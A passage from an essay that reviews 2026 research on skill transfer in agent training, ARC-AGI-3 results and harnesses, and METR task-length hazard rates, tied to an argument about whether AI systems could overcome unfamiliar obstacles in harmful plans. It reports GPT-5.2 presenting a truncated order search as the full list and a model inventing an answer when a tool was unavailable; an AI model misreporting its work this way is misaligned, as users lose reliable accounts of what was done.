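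Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, which seems right. There are only 24 ways to rank four environments, so an unrelated property could easily come close to matching the ranking by chance. Their follow-up experiment is stronger evidence because it changed one property and kept the tasks the same. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training attempts. The model trained on WebShop then scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% when trained without the added details and 21.9% before training. Its Sokoban score rose from 9.0% to 11.8% but stayed below the 14.1% it scored before training. The extra text works like the random colours and patterns that helped robots' vision carry over from simulation, though here most of the benefit was in reducing the losses caused by training.

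The demonstrations protected skills in the environments they covered but made other skills more likely to deteriorate. After training on WebShop, the version of the model without demonstrations scored 12.8% on Sokoban, about the same as before, while the version with them fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, makes the case for realism. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, describe its simulation of customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for working with them. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks, going through them once. The share of 150 held-out tasks it completed rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on tests from outside the company:

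| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Calling one function | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Customer service for a simulated retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting, because its tasks include running servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model completed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also took more steps per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, which may mean it checked more of its work.

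Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism. But they didn't train the same model in a simplified version of the shop, so the results can't separate the effect of realism from the effects of good grading or varied tasks. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the answer. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) provides evidence against the importance of realism. A small model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four types did better on mathematics tests outside its training than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

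### Thousands of artificial environments

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming problems into about 13,000 small environments, giving up almost all realism to get that many. In one, the model must find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. It can't write a program to do this, so it has to call a tool that reveals one number at a time and then submit an answer.

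Skills carried over well to new environments from the same source, where a model with 32 billion weights solved 30.1% of tasks before training and 81.0% after. On six outside tests, its average rose from 42.3% to 49.6%. It improved most on household chores, from 66.8% to 80.8%, and on customer service for a retailer, from 41.4% to 54.4%. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. The household chores came from ALFWorld, where other training had improved scores little in the experiments by Xi and colleagues. Du and colleagues used a sample of only 50 chores.

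Training the same model on 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, without reinforcement learning, raised its average on the outside tests to 47.9%. Reinforcement learning helped, but these demonstrations alone gave about three quarters of the gain.

Larger models gained more on the outside tests, up to 32 billion weights. The average gain was 2.8 points with 7 billion weights, 4.6 with 14 billion and 7.3 with 32 billion. The model with 72 billion weights gained 4.1 points on average, but it was trained for half as many steps. Even after training in thousands of environments, the smallest model often responded to a failure by calling the same tool again with the same inputs instead of trying another approach. *EnvScaler* (2026) also reports that small models learn strategies that carry over less well.

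The three studies measured gains in points, though on different models and tests:

| Study | Environments in training | Gain in the same or similar environments | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 1 | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Mehta and colleagues, 357 billion weights | 1 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Du and colleagues, 32 billion weights | about 13,000 | 50.9 | 7.3 |

Training on one detailed environment improved a large model's performance in environments it had not trained on almost as much as training on 13,000 small ones did for a medium-sized model. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to transfer unless the comparison uses the same model and accounts for how much the environments differ.

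### A familiar job with different rules

An environment can also become unfamiliar when its rules change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on map searches and calculations in which the tools always worked the same way. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning and the other on worked examples. Once both succeeded almost every time, the researchers changed the tools, the feedback or the subject.

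The copy trained by reinforcement learning coped better with most of the changes. It made fewer errors when the researchers replaced the tools' names with random labels, because it relied more on the written descriptions. It also held up when the job changed from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, which involves the same underlying steps of searching, selecting and confirming. The middle reading of coverage predicts this sort of transfer between tasks that differ on the surface but pose the same kind of problem.

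Both copies did badly when the researchers reversed the dependency between two tools. The instructions stated the new order, but the models often kept to the one from training. Both also struggled to recognise tasks that had become impossible. The copy trained by reinforcement learning would notice that a tool was unavailable but make up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues blame rewards designed as if every task had a solution. Developers risk the same problem when they filter impossible tasks out of training.

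They then added altered examples to the training of the copy that had learned from worked examples. Examples of refusing impossible tasks raised its rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.2%, but did not improve its accuracy when the tools' order was reversed. With examples of renamed and reworded tools, reversing the order lowered accuracy by 10.6 points instead of 28.0, but the rate of correct refusals was still only about 2%. Training on renamed and reworded tools therefore helped with reordered ones, but the two weaknesses needed different examples.

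### What small models can and can't tell us

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the environments were text games with a short list of commands. Leading models start with far more knowledge and train in many environments at once. If larger models carry skills over better, as Du and colleagues' results partly suggest, these experiments underestimate how well leading models do so.

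Experiments on small models could also overestimate how well skills carry over in leading models. A small model with little practice as an agent still has to learn basic skills, such as writing a command in the right format and continuing after the first step. It can learn these in almost any environment and use them in almost every other, but it only needs to learn them once. A leading model already has these skills, so training on one more environment may improve it less than the first environment improved the small model.

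Results from leading models avoid the problem of size, but the companies keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a model was trained on similar tasks. Suppose a leading language model controlled a simulated humanoid robot and completed most of its tasks. Moving a body is very different from editing code or filling in forms. If the developer had never trained the model to control robots, this would be stronger evidence of distant transfer than anything in the small studies.

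If a model controlled a robot well, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had trained on similar tasks. It might have practised in robot simulators, and it would probably have read a great deal of robotics code. The same doubt applies to the score OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got on ARC-AGI-3. Testers can reduce this doubt by building environments after a model's training has ended, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws from the previous three months.

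Leading models have sometimes failed at obstacles that look easy. In Surge AI's simulated shop, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders of a product. It set the search limit to ten results, the most the tool could return at once, and got exactly ten orders, going back only to 18 November. It still reported them as the full list. No error message appeared to prompt the troubleshooting routine. Later models may well handle this case, but it shows that models can miss even a very familiar kind of obstacle.

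### Whether more environments mean more transfer

The best evidence comes from studies that vary the number of training environments and keep the model the same. *RLVE* (2025) reports that each larger collection of training environments improved results on problems from 50 environments kept out of training. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, with slower growth after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar slowdown between 50 and 85 environments.

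However, *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding training environments sometimes made models that work from images worse. Training on 30 selected environments could produce better results than training on all 200. When the researchers replaced the images with text, a model trained on a mixture of environments scored 69.5, close to the 70.4 average for models trained separately in each environment. With images, the mixed-environment model scored 43.2 and the separate models averaged 48.4. The researchers kept total computation fixed as they added environments, so models got less practice in each one, which may explain part of the decline. The result still matters for agents that operate programs through screenshots.

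He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure the shape of the curve. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion weights and fitted the results to this formula:

−log(success rate) = floor + *K* × *n*^(−*α*)

Here *n* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, depending on which one the researchers varied. *α* sets how quickly failures fall as *n* grows, and *K* sets the level they start from. The floor is the level of failures that remains however large *n* becomes. For mathematics and coding tasks, *α* was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the failures above the floor, while doubling the tasks removed 16% and doubling the attempts 7%. With few environments, extra tasks barely helped.

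In other domains, He and colleagues could separate new worlds, such as a different app or code repository, from new tools and rules within the same world. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for new tools and rules. They stand by the ranking of these exponents but not their exact values. That caution is justified because their 128 software environments came from only 11 repositories.

He and colleagues found that changing the rules within a world helped only about as much as adding tasks. Most of the benefit came from new worlds, which bring new content as well as new rules. This complicates the position of Zhang and colleagues, who want developers to add rule sets instead of tasks. Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its possible states and actions, what each action does, what the agent sees and what feedback it gets. Two environments differ only if some way of probing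 them would give the agent different observations or feedback. Requiring a second employee to approve large payments therefore creates a new environment, while putting a new database behind the same screens doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that always works with the same stable software. For agents that face changing rules, they suggest measuring performance after a fixed number of steps in the new environment, so that a model that does badly at first but learns the rules would get credit for adapting.

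How well a skill carries over depends on how much the new environment differs from the training environments, as well as on how many of those there were. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) covers the easiest case, in which a model searches a fictional world with new facts but familiar rules, and the skill carries over well. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), average scores rose by 0.56 in held-out environments from the training families and by 0.63 in new families of a similar type. They rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups of more distant families, which changed the structure of the decision or limited how much the model could probe, much like the login system that locks an account after a few wrong guesses.

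Similarity between training tasks and new tasks doesn't always predict how well skills carry over. *CrossEnv* (2026) finds gains even on the new tasks least like those it trained on, and the gains don't consistently increase with similarity. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that, among six negotiation and social tasks, training on one task can help with a second more than training on the second helps with the first.

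Taken together, these results make it likely that transfer grows with the number of environments, provided they are different enough and the model gets enough practice in each. They don't show how far it can grow. The slowdown in *Agent-World* doesn't settle this, because the formula predicts smaller gains from each added environment even if the floor is zero. Suppose a model trained in 100 worlds succeeds at half the tasks in unfamiliar ones, and the exponent is 0.44. Its success rate would then depend on the floor as follows, using natural logarithms:

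| Worlds in training | Success with a floor of 0 | Success with a floor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74% |

A useful experiment would train copies of the same model on perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 distinct environments, with enough practice in each. The researchers would choose the test environments in advance, group them by how much they differ from the training environments, and plot each group's failure rate against the number of training environments. If the failure rate in the least familiar group kept falling towards zero, more environments would eventually prepare a model even for obstacles unlike those in its training. If it levelled off well above zero, that would support the view that such obstacles require something this training doesn't provide.

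Copying 10,000 websites at $20,000 each would cost $200 million, and websites alone wouldn't be varied enough. But a company that already owns thousands of environments could run much of the experiment by leaving some of them out of its next training run.

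## What the ARC-AGI-3 results say about adaptation

ARC-AGI-3 tests models in environments that the ARC Prize Foundation hoped no company's training would resemble. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. By November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97% and 100%. People can cite that rise as evidence either that training covers nearly everything or that models have learned to adapt.

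### Games without instructions

The benchmark consists of 135 hand-made games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing happens between turns. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the keys do. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers relied only on ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and fall, and left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

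ARC Prize also tried to design the games so that practice wouldn't help. It treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of these 110, the semi-private set, and keeps the rest for its annual contest. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

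The score for each completed level compares the AI's actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first try:

level score = (human actions / AI's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the points and the last 5/15. A model can therefore complete a level and still score near zero. For example, one that completes only the first level, in four times the human number of actions, scores about 0.4% for the game.

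High scores are also ambiguous. A model would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it scored perfectly on five out of every eight games and zero on the rest.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. In September ARC Prize began reporting results from a second harness, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

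| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. The standard scores from October onwards come from Faisal, and the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is in the last column because it differs from the model's standard score. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison and points out that the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%.

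Several smaller and open models have made little progress on ARC-AGI-3. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines 2.6%, and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%. Yet ARC Prize lists these models at 61%, 82% and 78%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-2, the older test with fixed puzzles.

### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One view of the grid takes up 4,096 characters, so Sol could see at most about 42 views at once, too few to cover a level in one public game that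 takes around 50 moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, summarises the conversation when it grows too long, so that the model can continue from the summary. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People who gave up on a game lost the points for its later levels, which lowered the average.

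Neither setting gives a model any information about a game. The model still has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning, so the extra 25 points measure how much forgetting had lowered its score. The comparison therefore helps to separate memory from adaptation. GPT-6 Astra's scores show the same effect. It scored at least 96.7% with the second harness at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. With effort set to none, the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit at that setting probably came from a better record of the game itself.

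But memory doesn't explain the improvement from one model to the next. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in July. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones in September.

Some harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With unchanged weights, Sol scored 95.4% on the 25 public games in Schema, compared with 13% and 38% in two other harnesses. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which Sol scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30%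 to 100%, inside its own agent system.

Outside teams normally have only the public games to work with, as *Schema* (2026) notes, and a method that works on some games may not work on others. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough but lacked the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that the scores depend on perception rather than planning.

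### How the models played

In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 0.5%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The most frequent was identifying what an action did without working out its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that dipped it by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

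The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and across the replays models wasted moves testing rules from Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Their training hurt them here because superficial resemblances led them to the wrong theory.

The third failure was winning a level without understanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while assuming that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

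All three are failures to form a good guess or to give up a bad one, and the troubleshooting routine helps least with those. But the harness may have caused some of them, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move might abandon even a good guess. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly suggested that its moves were mirrored, then went back to considering Tetris and Frogger. Forgetting explains Opus's failures less well, because Opus kept its wrong theories.

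By September the replays looked very different. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game and took notes in it. In a game with coloured mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, one note listed the order in which to change them and another recorded which cell controlled what. Under the standard prompt, a model is told little more than that it is playing a game, should try to win, and can carry its reply forward, so the shorthand was Astra's own idea.

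ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to the method Schema imposes. One explanation for the progress between July and September is that newer models had learned to do on their own what Sol did only when a harness required it.

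With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

The scoring doesn't count thinking, however, and a model can consider thousands of possibilities before it moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes the more basic objection that comparing a model's action count with people's doesn't establish how well the model can adapt. A player who had practised similar games would also need fewer moves to work out a new one.

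### Reading the scores as coverage

AI companies may have trained their models on large numbers of games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, partly because Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbers unprompted, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't measure how much it had helped. They concluded that reasoning in current models depends on "knowledge coverage". If so, models began to do well on ARC-AGI-3 once companies had trained them on interactive games as well.

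Developers had time to train on similar games, because ARC Prize released the first three in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra came out. Such games suit reinforcement learning well, since they run fast, restart from an identical state and check for success automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* describes training on generated lookalikes as a way to raise scores without improving anything else. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge in July claimed that developers always beat these benchmarks this way, but gave no evidence.

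Skilled people can design a system that scores highly on the ARC-AGI-3 games without using a leading model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. According to ARC Prize, the team's winning entry at the halfway stage was built on a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python.

The low scores of some smaller and open models also fit this reading. These models solve about 80% of the fixed puzzles but fail at almost every game, perhaps because their developers have trained them for the puzzles and not yet for the games. Alternatively, learning by experiment may require a larger model.

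Some evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra's improvement was narrow. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as the model it replaced, and lower scores in some areas, including reasoning over long texts. A large general improvement in adaptation might have raised scores on more tests, though tests of knowledge and office work may not depend much on adaptation.

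### Reading the scores as adaptation

The private games give some reason to think that models really adapt. Practice on similar games could teach a model to expect levels, keys and a goal somewhere on the screen, but the model would still have to learn how each private game works by playing it. The designers also chose mechanics for the private games that overlap little with those of the public games.

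Sol's three scores are also some evidence against the coverage reading. If a better memory and a more disciplined method could take a fixed model from 13% to 95%, the model already had most of the necessary ability in July. We then don't need to suppose that OpenAI spent the summer training its next model on similar games. But all three scores come from public games, which Sol could have seen in training, and this weakens the argument.

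Outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that Sol completed a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ends. This is better evidence that Sol can handle new material than that it can discover a new type of rule, because the game is a sequel and its training data may include a great deal about the original.

Both readings may well be partly right. DeepMind's AdA trained on billions of tasks, many with hidden rules, and learned to discover rules it had never encountered. A language model that practised on thousands of lookalike games might likewise have learned how to experiment. In that case, the practice would explain the score and the adaptation would still be real, though perhaps only in small worlds with regular rules.

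The companies have not released the facts needed to decide between these possibilities. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open whether its training included the public games or others like them. If it did, it would matter how many games there were, how closely they resembled ARC's, and whether they hid their rules and goals. A developer could test the effect by training two copies of a model, one with such games and one without, and running both on the private set.

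ARC Prize has not accused anyone of overfitting to the new games. In September it called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet's standard, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

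### What this means for the argument about danger

If practice on similar games explains the scores, companies prepared their models within six months of launch for a test designed to resist practice. That would strengthen the premise that training covers most obstacles, at least those that a company can simulate, reset and check. But a perfect score would then be weak evidence of how a model handles obstacles that nobody has simulated. A model could master all 135 games and still never guess that the package server is counting people. Weak adaptation would still offer some protection, in proportion to how much of a harmful plan lies outside what companies have trained for.

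If broad training did produce real adaptation, the reassurance would fail sooner, because it depends on models being bad at working out unfamiliar rules. The four-step argument would hardly be needed, since a system could get past many obstacles missing from its training. Even a partial ability to do this would let it complete far more long runs, as the earlier example with 200 obstacles showed.

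The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure how often a system would get past unfamiliar obstacles in real operation, though. Every game opens with an easy level, and at least two people have solved it. Most wrong guesses use up only a few moves, and ARC Prize doesn't stop a model until it has used five times as many moves as humans needed on a level. An unfamiliar login system has no tutorial and may lock the account after five attempts. A model could adapt very well in the games and still do badly where it has to learn from one or two observations, or where the rules change in response to what it does.

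Under either reading, low scores are less reassuring than they seem. Sol's 7.8% in July depended on the harness as well as the model, since turning on two settings nearly tripled its score on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness it used for the models still below 6%, so some of them may be able to learn far more about an unfamiliar system than their scores suggest.

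## What only appears in runs longer than the training episodes

An ARC-AGI-3 game ends when the player finishes the last level or runs out of moves, and a training episode ends in much the same way. Many jobs have no such ending. An agent that keeps a company's books works for months, and a mistake in the first week can cause problems in the tenth. If training episodes end long before then, some obstacles will never appear in them, no matter how many environments the AI developer builds.

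### Why trainers limit the length of an episode

The simplest reason is computation. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, an episode of 200 steps produces 100,000 tokens, and one of 2,000 steps produces a million. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so ten times the length means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Agents that watch a screen can also fill the model's context window quickly, since an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, according to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

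The trainer also has to keep a separate environment running for every attempt. A single update may need thousands of attempts at once, and Wolfe quotes a team whose 512 simultaneous containers crashed the program that managed them. Longer episodes keep each container busy for longer, so some systems limit episodes very tightly. Wolfe describes one called ToRL, which trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Most of its experiments let the model run code only once per problem. Allowing a second run improved results moderately but made training much less efficient.

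More computing power helps less with credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices led to the outcome. If one choice out of 2,000 decided the outcome, basic GRPO still reinforces the other 1,999 just as strongly. These errors average out over many attempts, but the longer each attempt is, the fewer a trainer can run.

Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks, 13% of 200-step tasks and about one in 500 million 2,000-step tasks. Nearly every group of attempts at the longest tasks would consist entirely of failures, and the agent would learn nothing from them. To reach the 2% pass rate that some trainers look for, the agent would need to get 99.8% of steps right before training on those tasks began.

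### How often a short episode contains a late obstacle

Suppose an obstacle first appears after an average of 2,000 steps, with the same chance of appearing at every step until it does. If episodes stop at 200 steps, the share that contain it is:

1 − e^(−200/2,000) ≈ 9.5%

Running ten times as many episodes from the same starting state produces ten times as many encounters with the obstacle, but the share of episodes that meet it stays at 9.5%. A run of 5,000 steps has a 92% chance of meeting it.

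This is a fairly mild case, because a million short episodes would still contain about 95,000 encounters. The problem is worse when an obstacle becomes more likely as a run goes on. The table compares three timing patterns, all with an average of 2,000 steps before the obstacle appears.

| When the obstacle appears | Share of 200-step episodes with it | Share of 5,000-step runs with it |
|---|---|---|
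| Same chance at every step | 9.5% | 92% |
| Chance per step grows in proportion to the steps taken | 0.8% | 99% |
| Always at step 2,000 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the bookkeeping agent has been working for a month. Its permission to read the bank account lapses after 30 days, which resembles the bottom row. Its budget for paid company searches runs out gradually. The maker of the accounting software might change the format of an exported file on any day, as in the top row. A supplier the agent has paid late twice starts to demand payment in advance. The agent also recorded a customer's payment twice on the second day, and nobody notices until the month's totals don't match the bank's.

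A trainer could include several of these in a short episode. A permission can lapse at step 20 as easily as at step 2,000, so on the middle reading of coverage, where training on the same kind of obstacle is enough, the agent might already be prepared for it. The duplicated payment is harder to include because the delay is part of the problem. The error message points to the monthly total, but the cause is perhaps 1,500 steps back, in a part of the record the agent may no longer have. The supplier's new terms also depend on what the agent did earlier.

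Even when a short episode contains a late obstacle, the agent may learn little from it. If getting past the obstacle takes 50 steps, the obstacle has to appear in the first 150, which happens in only 7% of episodes in the mild case. Suppose one of eight attempts meets the obstacle and gets past it, and the other seven never meet it and also succeed. All eight rewards are equal, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the recovery. If that one attempt had failed, GRPO would have penalised it heavily, and the agent would have had no example of what to do instead. If no episode reaches the obstacle, it never enters the log a developer would use to estimate the missing mass.

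### Whether long tasks fail at a constant rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides the best-known evidence on long tasks. It gives agents software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of results that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months.

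Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. A long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. If the chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work, known as the hazard, is always the same, then:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. With a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about 12% of three-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 51 seconds or less.

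The constant-hazard formula also predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The formula predicts 44 minutes for the latter, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

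In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 but falls as a task goes on when *k* is below 1, so in the second case an agent that has survived the early part becomes less likely to fail. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the formula gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25 minutes.

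The difference is large for long projects. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | *k* = 0.6, as fitted for agents | *k* = 0.37, as fitted for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 400 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard really falls, long runs are less of a problem for the coverage and troubleshooting views than they seem. An agent that got through the first week would face less risk in each later week, whereas late obstacles would raise the risk.

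### Why the curve may not show what happens during a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curve can't show that the hazard falls during a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and some are easier than others. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 16 hours and half have a half-life of one hour. The agent would complete 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If all the tasks shared one constant hazard, 36% at eight hours would imply only 13% at 16. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, but the hazard is constant in every task, and the successes at 16 hours come almost entirely from the easier half.

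Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper, and METR's data show that tasks do vary this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts at the same task also help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance of completing a one-hour task in both of two attempts should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task of the same sort in one. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success will be longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it will be shorter.

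Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, and it did not show a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two datasets, comparisons between attempts made at different times suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer dataset, they suggested the same for three of the five leading models that could be compared this way. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the results for all ten leading models in the newer dataset were compatible with a constant hazard.

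These results are some evidence against the reassuring interpretation of Ord's second analysis, but they rest on assumptions the data can't confirm. One is that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Each METR task has only one length, so an apparent rise in the hazard could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs.

A constant hazard also fits short tasks poorly. It implies that a 30-minute task carries 15 times the accumulated risk of a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how difficulty changes with the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, while outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30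 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

### How well METR can measure the longest tasks

The longest tasks matter most here, but METR's data on them have been the weakest. METR (2026) said in a March note that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It estimated that reasonable alternative curves could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and double its 80% horizon. Changes that large would raise the ratio of GPT-5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon from 0.18 to as much as 0.56. Ord's constant-hazard prediction of 0.32 is within that range, so this ratio alone can't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

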